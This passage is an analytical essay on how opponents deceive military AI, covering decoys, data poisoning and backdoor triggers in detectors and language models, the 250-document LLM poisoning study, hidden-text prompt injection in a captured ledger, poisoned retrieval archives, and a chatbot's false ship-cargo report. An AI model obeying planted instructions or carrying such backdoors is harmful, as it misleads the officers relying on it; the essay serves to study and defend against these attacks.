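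The 2022 team also left out decoys, which pose a different problem for Blue.

### The arithmetic of decoys

A patch has to stop the detector from recognising a launcher, whereas a decoy has to make it recognise one where there is none. Red can often achieve this by building something that looks like a launcher. A proxy model may help Red choose which details to copy, but a carpenter can also build an effective decoy from a good photograph.

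Suppose Blue searches 10,000 objects that include 100 launchers. Its detector finds 90 of the launchers, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 99 false alarms. The detector's precision, the share of flagged objects that are launchers, is therefore 90/189, or about 48%.

Red then adds 300 decoys, and the detector flags 80% of them. That adds 240 false alarms and reduces precision to 90/429, or 21%. The detector still finds the same 90 launchers, so Blue would see no decline if it measured only recall.

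The table shows what happens as Red adds decoys. The last column assumes that Blue has 150 missiles and fires each at a different box chosen at random, and that each missile destroys whatever it hits.

| Decoys | Boxes | Precision | Launchers destroyed with 150 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 48% | 71 |
| 100 | 269 | 33% | 50 |
| 300 | 429 | 21% | 31 |
| 900 | 909 | 10% | 15 |

Blue can have analysts check the boxes first. At the 72 seconds per decision implied by the US Army's goal, checking the 240 extra boxes would take one analyst 4.8 hours, or a team of 20 about 14 minutes. The team could do this once, but could not keep it up if Red moved the decoys every 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues expect that enough false alarms could force Blue to ignore the AI system.

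A higher detection threshold would help only a little, because good decoys resemble launchers. Suppose it reduces the ordinary false alarm rate to 0.25% and the share of decoys flagged to 40%, but also reduces recall to 60%. Precision then rises from 21% to 29%, but Blue misses 40 launchers instead of 10.

Zhang and colleagues note that Blue can also learn from decoys by immediately training its model on the false positives they cause. But Blue first has to find out which objects were decoys, for example by flying closer or examining the debris after a strike. Red can then change its decoys or make its real launchers look like the old decoys. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, War on the Rocks, 2019) describes a similar trick with radio messages. Red could add the telltale flaws of computer-generated fakes to its genuine messages so that Blue's software would dismiss them.

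### Evidence from the field

Commercial satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought they were crude protection against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. This is plausible, since the models would have learned mostly from pictures of bare wings. But neither the images nor her remark shows that any weapon missed a bomber because of the tyres.

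Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 does not show whether tyres placed on aircraft can fool automated target recognition. Ukrainian video shows tyres on some of the bombers that the drones reached, so the tyres did not provide complete protection. But people steered the drones for at least part of the flight, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

In August 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told *The Washington Post* that wooden decoys of an American rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. If this is true, the decoys wasted expensive weapons, but Ukraine benefited from the claim. According to the official, Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed their positions to warships. The account does not mention AI, so the decoys may have fooled only people. Software might be better or worse than people at recognizing decoys in the same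 video.

Good evidence is hard to get because armies benefit from keeping successful tricks secret, and researchers often depend on one side for access. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, thank Ukraine's armed forces for supporting several research visits. Such visits can produce valuable evidence, but a full account would also need records from the Russian units that chose the targets.

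Armed forces are already preparing to fool enemy sensors. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), the head of the US Army's Cyber Center of Excellence was leading efforts to field decoys that "raise the noise floor" around friendly units by filling the radio spectrum with ambiguous signals. An enemy would still detect something in the area, but could not tell exactly what or where it was. According to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), China's armed forces are teaching troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them. Reports of this training give little indication of how often the deception works.

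### Will AI help hiders or finders more?

AI is better and faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered scene, but opponents can deceive it. Geist and Blumenthal argued that AI might help hiders at least as much as finders. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* likewise describes the main near-term use of AI in war as "find and fool". Some people argue instead that sensors and AI will leave armies nowhere to hide. *War on the Rocks* points out that American commanders have expected this for decades. In the 1990s one military leader predicted that US forces would be able to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the Earth by 2025.

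RAND returned to the question in January 2026 with *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which examines hiding against finding as one of four contests that AI may change. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to improve finding by quickly combining data from a growing number of sensors. But hiders can still compete if they invest in new methods of deception, according to the key findings, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted. They recommend that the United States develop AI tools to deceive an opponent's sensors.

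ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's proposal for "fog of war machines", software that plans and runs a deception campaign. It could direct physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. It could also reveal some real forces to confuse the opponent. Past deceptions often depended on talented amateurs, whereas this software would try to maximise confusion within a budget and keep updating the plan.

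Geist and Blumenthal had already used the phrase in 2019. Geist also co-wrote the RAND report, so the two publications are not independent support for the idea.

The report also argues that combining information from several sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every large case. Suppose a camera and a radar each report ten objects, and Blue must work out which reports belong together. There are about 3.6 million possible pairings, but a standard algorithm can find the best one quickly. The problem becomes NP-hard with a third sensor, whose ten reports raise the number of combinations to about 13 trillion. Every decoy that appears on all three sensors makes the problem larger.

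This makes deception possible but does not guarantee success. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and companies routinely find good answers to NP-hard problems such as planning delivery routes. Blue doesn't need the best possible combination of reports if a good one is enough to find the launcher. The report's other argument, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have, is stronger. If Red has put a real launcher and an identical dummy under identical roofs, Blue cannot use extra computing power to work out which is which.

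However, Red has to keep the real launcher and the dummy looking identical over time. The real launcher's crew needs food and fuel, and its lorries leave tracks. If Blue watches both roofs for a month and sees deliveries to only one, it can ignore the dummy without having to recognise the launcher by its shape. Red would have to send lorries to the dummy as well, leaving fewer to supply its real forces.

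## Corrupting training data and the documents a system reads

Paint, reflectors and decoys mislead a detector Blue has already trained. Red can also tamper with the pictures and text a model learns from, or with the documents a language model reads while answering a question. A model learns its decision rules from data, so anyone who manipulates the data can change those rules, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns in official guidance.

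### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

The crudest poisoning attack makes a model worse in general. Red can do this by corrupting labels, and the effect depends heavily on which ones. Suppose 100 of Blue's training pictures show vehicles under trees, 60 of them launchers and 40 lorries, all too blurred for the model to tell apart. The model does best by giving all 100 the more common label, "launcher". If Red swaps 11 labels at random, about 58 pictures are still labelled "launcher" and the model's output does not change. If Red instead changes 11 "launcher" labels to "lorry", only 49 "launcher" labels remain, and the trained model calls every such vehicle a lorry.

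Blue can discover this kind of damage by testing the model on pictures whose labels it trusts, so the damaged model may never reach the field. Red may still benefit, because Blue has to find the bad data and retrain the model.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In training, the model minimises a sum with two parts:

Σ L( f_θ(x_i), y_i ) + Σ L( f_θ(T(x_j)), y* )

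The first part covers the clean pictures and their correct labels. In the second, T adds the trigger to picture x_j, and y* is the label Red wants. The two parts hardly conflict, because no clean picture contains the trigger, so the model can fit both without scoring lower on clean pictures.

### From the photograph to the battlefield

Suppose Red wants a white triangle to make a launcher look like a lorry to Blue's detector.

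1. **Collection.** Red slips pictures of launchers with white triangles into a collection that Blue will download or buy.
2. **Labelling.** The pictures need the label "lorry". If the collection comes with labels, Red supplies the false ones itself. If Blue labels its own pictures, an honest labeller will write "launcher" and spoil the attack, so Red needs someone inside the labelling firm.
3. **Training.** The model learns to recognise launchers, and also that a white triangle means "lorry".
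4. **Testing.** Clean test pictures contain no triangles, so the model passes. If Blue takes its test pictures from the poisoned collection, the model passes again, because its wrong answers match the wrong labels.
5. **Use.** Red paints triangles on its launchers, perhaps years later.

Red never gets confirmation that the poisoning worked. Blue may since have dropped the collection, cropped out the triangles or replaced the model. A commander who relies on a triangle when he drives a launcher into the open risks his crew on work that someone did long ago and could not check.

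### Enemy equipment as training data

Blue can avoid some of these risks by taking and labelling its own photographs. But if the photographs show Red's equipment, Red decides what that equipment looks like and when anyone can see it.

Three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, give a hypothetical example in an article for the Modern War Institute. Red knows that Blue wants pictures of Red's armoured vehicles, so it paints a red star on every vehicle that Blue may be watching. Blue's model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When war starts, Red removes the stars from its own vehicles and paints them on civilian ones.

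An example with invented numbers shows why this would work. Blue has 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show Red tanks, and 950 of those tanks carry the star. The rule "a star means a tank" is right on 99.5% of the pictures. Recognising a tank by its shape is harder and might be right on 97%, so the model will rely on the star. It will also do very well on test pictures from the same years. If Red then removes the stars and paints them on 200 lorries, a model that used only the star would find no tanks and raise 200 false alarms. A real model would also use the shape and do somewhat better.

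Every label in this example is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, as opposed to a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker also changes the labels. Starck and colleagues compare poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, the deception before the Normandy landings in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead the Germans about where to concentrate their defences.

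Red could plant the white triangle in the same way. If every milk lorry near its bases carries a triangle for two years, Blue's labellers will correctly write "lorry", and the model may learn that a triangle means there is no launcher. This would probably work less well than false labels, because the training data would contain no launchers with triangles, but Red would not need access to Blue's data.

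Red's staging has limits. Red has to keep the stars on vehicles across many garrisons for years, and its own soldiers will post pictures of vehicles without them. Blue may have older photographs, or pictures of the same tank in the army of a country that bought it. Blue can also erase the star digitally and see whether the model still finds the tank. But Blue would have to suspect the star to run that test, and Red could choose a less noticeable feature, such as the way crews fold a tarpaulin. Starck and colleagues point out that the volume of images is a weakness, because analysts cannot verify that each one shows an enemy armoured vehicle, or that together they cover every type.

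### A test on military vehicles

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested a dirty-label attack on detectors of military vehicles. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, had to build their own dataset because so few military datasets are public. It contains 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes (civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks). Most of the images were taken from the ground, and the vehicles are fairly large in the frame.

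The attack adapts BadDet, a published method for poisoning object detectors. The team blended a small colourful patch into a share of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and put the patch on every test image to see how often it made the detectors output "military truck".

The table gives results for nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels square. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well each detector still performed on clean images.

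| Detector | Images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 95% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

This attack is a poor choice for Red. Red must poison at least a third of the training images for it to succeed even moderately often, and by then the detector does so badly on clean images that Blue would notice. BadDet had reported success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two civilian datasets with 30% of the images poisoned.

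It is also doubtful that the patch caused the misclassifications, because the detectors often labelled clean images "military truck" about as frequently as patched ones, and sometimes more so. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled images impaired the model's training, which would mean the attack mostly did general damage rather than creating a backdoor. They conclude that poisoning attacks on object detectors are underdeveloped, but warn that stealthier clean-label methods already exist for classifiers and would be a much greater risk if someone adapted them to detectors.

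### Finding the poisoned pictures

The second half of the study is about detection. AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary things well and strange things badly. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Rebuild the image and measure the error at each pixel.
2. Slide a window of 25 by 25 pixels over the image and average the error inside it.
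3. Take the largest of these averages.
4. Compare it with the errors on a small set of images known to be clean, and flag the image if it lies in, say, the top 5% of that distribution.

Liezenga and colleagues scored AutoDetect by the chance that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on the military images and about 0.97 on two civilian collections. PAD, an earlier method for locating patches, scored 0.90 on the military images but only 0.63 on the larger civilian collection. Three methods from factory inspection did no better than guessing on that collection, apparently because they rely on normal images looking alike.

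Half of the test images were poisoned, which makes any detection method look better than it would in practice. If only 100 of 10,000 images were poisoned, and AutoDetect caught 95% of them but also flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would flag 590 images, of which 95 would be poisoned. A person can look through 590 images in a day, so this would still be useful, although five poisoned images would remain in the collection.

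The main weakness is with small patches. With the standard window, the score on the larger civilian collection dropped to 0.53 for 15-pixel patches and 0.50 for 10-pixel patches. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a model well enough to matter, but their own attack results don't support that. With 30% of the images poisoned, the 15-pixel patch had the highest success rate on one detector and the 10-pixel patch had the highest on the other, though the results vary so much that this may be chance.

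The method also needs clean images for comparison (99 for the military collection). People can check 99 images by hand for pasted patches, but they would be less likely to flag a red star on a tank. If the star is in the clean set, the method will treat it as normal.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models learn from so much text that an attacker could not poison a third of it. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of it, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

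Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained some models of each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which gave the largest models more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that ratio. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

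The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's writing, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and all the models poisoned with 250 or more documents ended above 200.

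In a second experiment, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the total. Similar phrases did not set off the backdoor, so a tester who tries phrases at random is unlikely to find it.

This result is closer to the Dutch one in absolute numbers than in percentages. Thirty per cent of the Dutch collection is at most about 440 images. If the absolute number is also what matters for detectors, a few hundred images might be enough in a military collection of 150,000, the size of Project Maven's first training sets, and Blue would see little loss of accuracy. This is a guess, because Liezenga's team used only one collection in its attack.

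The finding about language models has several limits. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents can compromise a language model "of any size", but the largest in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and some models that anyone can download now have hundreds of billions. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn and of little use to Red, since a staff officer would notice it at once and stop using the software. Red would rather have a model that leaves one brigade out of every summary. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such complicated behaviour takes more examples.

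They also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, in which a company turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. Earlier studies of this question had mixed results. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. An opponent who puts poisoned documents on the web cannot be sure that they will get through a company's filters or that the backdoor will survive whatever the company does to the model afterwards.

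The team's last experiment is more relevant to armed forces, which often take a finished model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller collection of their own. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The backdoor removed a safety rule, which is more serious than producing gibberish, and it went in at the last stage of training, so less training followed that could remove it. But Red would have to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning collection, for instance through a contractor, and the team notes that few people have studied how feasible that is.

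### Instructions hidden in a document

Red can also attack through the documents a model reads, without changing the model itself. An aid that summarises intelligence reports receives one long text containing the developer's rules, then the officer's question, then the reports. The model has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in this text reliably separates the instructions it should follow from those that appear inside a report. In a prompt injection, Red exploits this by placing instructions in a document the model will read.

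For example, Red might leave behind a laptop containing a genuine supply ledger with an added line of white text that instructs any software to describe the unit as short of fuel. A person reading the ledger would see only the figures. If the model follows this instruction, Blue's officer gets a fluent summary that contradicts the ledger. He could catch the error by opening the ledger, but the summary was meant to save him from doing that.

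Researchers have carried out similar attacks on commercial products. According to ExecutiveGov, one experiment used a planted prompt to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another took over a smart-home system. Both attacks depended on what the software could access. A manipulated model can mislead its reader even if it only writes summaries, and if it is connected to files and other programs, it can also leak data or trigger actions.

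Red can test its hidden sentence on the public version of Blue's model, though not on the classified system itself. It can also put differently worded instructions into many files. A failed attempt does Red little harm, although an analyst who finds the white text will know that Red is trying to manipulate the system.

### False documents

A planted document does not have to contain any instruction. It can simply be false. Many language-model aids search an archive before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns each passage in the archive into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It does the same with the officer's question q, and compares the question with each passage d:

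similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Passages about the same subject get a score near 1. The software gives the model the few highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, and the model writes its answer from them.

The size of the archive gives little protection here. Red needs to supply only most of the top five results for one question, a tiny share of a million documents. This is hard for a question about a capital city, which has thousands of genuine reports, but much easier for one about a village where a brigade may or may not have arrived, which might have only three. Red can also write its text to resemble the question it expects Blue to ask.

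Several copies of one story can also look like confirmation. Suppose Blue thinks there is a 10% chance that the brigade has moved, and that a report of the move is four times as likely if it has moved as if it hasn't. Three independent reports raise the chance to 88%. If all three come from a single Red office, they count as only one report, and the chance is 31% at most, or lower if Blue knows who wrote them. A language model given three websites with different names may be unable to tell whether their reports are independent.

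The best-known large-scale attempt to do this is by the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* study that describes the network's coordinated effort to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. It also cites follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

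The network's pages do get into chatbot answers, but ExecutiveGov does not report how often, and citations alone would be a poor measure of influence. A chatbot may cite a page in order to call it false, or because the user asked about the network. A good measurement would count how often chatbots repeat a false claim as fact, on which subjects, and with web search switched on or off. Comparing results with and without search would separate false claims the chatbot has just found online from those the model learned in training. The operator can immediately block a website that supplies a false claim, but blocking it does not remove a claim the model has already learned.

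### What classified networks keep out

A classified network has no open connection to the internet, which closes some of these routes. For instance, a hidden instruction cannot easily send secrets back to Red. But the models come from outside the network. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, and cite press reports that the military now relies more on OpenAI's. Commercial companies train such models, including those on GenAI.mil, partly on public text. Moving a trained model onto a classified network does not change its parameters, so if it has a backdoor, the backdoor remains. Red still has to get the trigger inside, but a captured document or an intercepted message could carry it.

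Decision-support systems also use outside data. *The Data Is the Target*, an essay by Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco first published by Lawfare on 19 November 2026 and reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, argues that these systems become both more useful and more exposed as they take in more data. The essay describes a Chinese commercial ship that the US military nearly boarded after an AI system with access to intercepted signals and open sources led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Bresnick and Probasco present this as a danger of combining different kinds of data and do not claim that anyone planted the evidence. Planted evidence could presumably cause the same kind of mistake.

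Armed forces have good reasons to accept the risk. Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force general who worked in intelligence and cyber operations, argued for years that classified analysis should use public information. After an explosion in Kabul in 2014, she used a Twitter feed to identify the vehicle and intersection and find early casualty estimates while official channels still had nothing, according to SC Media's *'The Flip'*. She now worries more about bad data coming in than about secrets getting out. She cites a count of 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. The figure comes from Cyabra, a company she advises, and most of that content was probably not aimed at software.

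O'Brien's more useful point to her audience was about security checks: "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true." A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that nobody has changed a photograph since the drone took it, but not that the tank in the photograph normally carries a red star.

Curating data helps most when the dataset is small. One person reading a document a minute for eight hours a day can finish a fine-tuning collection of 10,000 documents in three weeks. Reading the training text of Souly's largest model would take the same person almost 900 years, if its documents were as long as the poisoned ones. Blue can therefore inspect what it adds to a model but has to trust the supplier for the rest. It can seldom build everything itself. Liezenga and colleagues write that developing military detectors without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely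 slow and sometimes impossible.

A force could also train its models on classified material. Scale AI, an American company, markets Donovan, a chatbot that customers can fine-tune on sensitive or classified government data. Red would find it much harder to add false documents to such a collection than to the web. It can still influence what goes in, because a secret archive consists largely of observations of Red, including its radio traffic, its parked vehicles and the statements of its defectors. If Red staged any of these, classification would prevent outsiders from pointing out the mistake. Adding more genuine secrets would not necessarily dilute the poisoned examples, because their effect seems to depend more on their number than on their share of the data.

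Training a model on secrets also gives an opponent a new way to discover them. Starck and colleagues describe an inference attack, in which the attacker sends inputs to a model, studies the outputs and trains a second model to predict whether a given item was in the training data. If Blue trained its detector on secret photographs of a new Red weapon, Red could learn that Blue has seen the weapon. The attacker needs access to the model, so a detector on a drone that Red can shoot down and collect is at greater risk than one in a guarded server room.

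There is little public evidence of how well an opponent could poison a closed military system. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) nevertheless argues that the United States should use covert action to poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI, and that this is operationally viable. Those adversaries guard their data too, so anyone who accepts that poisoning could work against them should expect them to try it against the United States.

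## From a wrong output to a wrong decision

A model's error harms Blue only when people act on it, or do nothing because of it. An operator usually sees the output first, then the staff turn it into a report or a plan, and a commander decides. Any of them could stop the error. In the spring of 2026, an error passed through most of the steps in a similar process, and US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

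### The Chinese ship

CNN published the story on 18 September 2026 as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran, an intelligence report had gone round the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's anonymous sources described the following sequence:

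1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related.
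3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and planes were already in the air.
5. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

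Some parts of this account are better sourced than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's story at length, shows that CNN had four sources for the plan to intercept the ship, but only two each for the boarding party and the planes. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second claim is an opinion, and Beijing might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

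CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Bresnick and Probasco's essay gives Iran as the ship's supposed destination, but CNN did not specify one, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

There is no known hostile manipulation in this case. The facts fit an ordinary "hallucination", a false statement that a language model makes up. One source told CNN that such errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. But a false document planted by an opponent could have passed through the same process, and nothing in steps 3 and 4 would have stopped it.

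Step 3 probably made the error harder to catch. Unlike an analyst who sees a claim in a chat window, an officer who receives it in the usual format doesn't know where it came from. Military decision-makers are also accustomed to treating such reports as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Any doubt the analyst had could disappear in the reformatting. Someone finally caught the error simply by looking into how the report had been put together.

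### Why operators accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too heavily on an automated aid. It leads people to miss something because the aid did not flag it (an omission error) or to follow the aid when better evidence contradicts it (a commission error).

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on a simulated flight task. Some of them had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, but the computer was only usually right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without a computer. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

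A more recent experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), is closer to targeting. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as enemy or ally, and then had to identify one of them without its mark. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Most participants changed their answer when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The researchers had deliberately made the task hard, so participants had good reason to doubt themselves, but they were wrong to treat the random advice as informative, especially since the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

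Expertise helps, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the team had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
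| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise, and a little of it may do harm. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This may bear on a complaint from several of CNN's sources, relayed in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, that younger analysts trust AI tools too readily. Younger analysts may know more about chatbots than their seniors, but they have less experience reading documents such as cargo manifests.

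None of these people was a soldier at war. Combat raises the stakes, which might make people more careful, but it also tires them. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Link 16, the radio network on which US ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators cited the crew's "expectation and false belief" that the network and the identification equipment were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

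The crew fired at a second fighter 92 seconds later and missed. They were about to fire at a third when somebody shouted "abort", according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). Some of them had been on duty for more than nine hours, and investigators also found a fault in the identification software. Neither account mentions AI or enemy interference. The case shows how a crew can keep trusting equipment that has stopped working, even when their own pilots' lives are at stake.

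### Losing trust, and Red's choice of moment

Operators can also trust a model too little. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

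A simple formula shows how much one error ought to matter. If an analyst starts with no opinion and has seen s correct outputs out of n, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is correct is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 98 correct outputs out of 98, this gives 99/100, or 99%. One mistake lowers it to 99/101, about 98%. If the mistake was random, an analyst who switches off the software at that point has overreacted. If Red caused it with a trick it can repeat, the next launcher with the same disguise will also get through, and the 98 successes are almost no evidence of how the software will handle that disguise. The analyst needs to know the cause of the error before deciding how much trust to withdraw.

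Red can exploit this by leaving the software alone, or even making its forces easy to find, until analysts stop checking. It can then use its best deception on the day of the offensive. In the mammography study, ten correct suggestions built up trust in the same way. Egypt did something similar to Israel's human analysts before October 1973 by holding repeated exercises near the Suez Canal until another build-up no longer looked alarming.

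Red can instead cause obvious errors early, so that Blue's officers stop relying on a system that mostly works. Red then gains whenever they ignore a correct warning.

Both approaches have drawbacks. To build up Blue's trust in the model, Red may have to let Blue find and destroy real launchers, and Blue may replace the model before Red can use its deception. Causing errors early reveals the trick to Blue and gives its engineers time to retrain the model. Waiting therefore suits an opponent who has one reliable deception and controls when the fighting starts. An opponent with many easily produced tricks has less reason to wait.

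### Whether human review is worth its cost

The cases of the Chinese ship and the third fighter can support arguments both for and against human review. In both, people stopped an error at the last moment, but by then the report had already passed an analyst and the cruiser had already fired twice.

The radiologists' results give a rough estimate of when review helps. The table assumes that the radiologists would be just as accurate whatever share of the suggestions was correct.

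| Share of AI suggestions that are right | Following the AI every time | With inexperienced reviewers | With very experienced reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 71% |
| 40% | 40% | 44% | 60% |

When a system is very accurate, human review makes the results worse because people overrule many correct suggestions. Experienced reviewers help only when the system's accuracy is below about 72%, and inexperienced ones only when it is below about 49%. The exact thresholds mean little outside this experiment, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same general pattern when they pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI was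 better.

A test on ordinary data may therefore make reviewers look like a waste of time. Reviewers matter more against an active opponent, because Red can sharply lower the system's accuracy on the few objects it most wants to protect. Review takes staff time every day but may help Blue only on the day Red attacks.

How much human review slows a force depends on which decisions people review. At the wartime rate of about 340 strikes a day, an hour of checking for each target would take 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for a force that size. But screening at the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would keep 167 people busy at any moment, even at ten minutes per decision. Blue could have people check slowly before each strike and let software sort the rest, but this would not help find launchers that the software missed.

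Even the slower check is rushed when a war begins. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Air Force Times. One American missile hit an Iranian elementary school. Central Command had reportedly taken the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school, and inquiries focused on whether a person had verified the target.

People disagree about whether to blame AI for this. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which puts the death toll at more than 150, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame humans. Three Democratic senators instead cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data in a strike in Minab, apparently the same one. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their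 letter asks inspectors general to investigate both that strike and the ship case, but the material they released does not independently establish the failures. The two explanations are compatible, because people may have failed to update a record and software may have passed it on faster than anyone could check it.

A shortage of qualified reviewers makes this worse. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for the work in 2017. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Officials told CNN that the US government also has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and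 China*.

### Attack or malfunction?

Even when Blue catches an error, it still has to work out whether Red caused it, and the screen will not show this. The cause may be a training picture from years ago or a pattern on a lorry that has since driven off. Engineers often cannot explain why a network gave a particular answer, even with full access to it.

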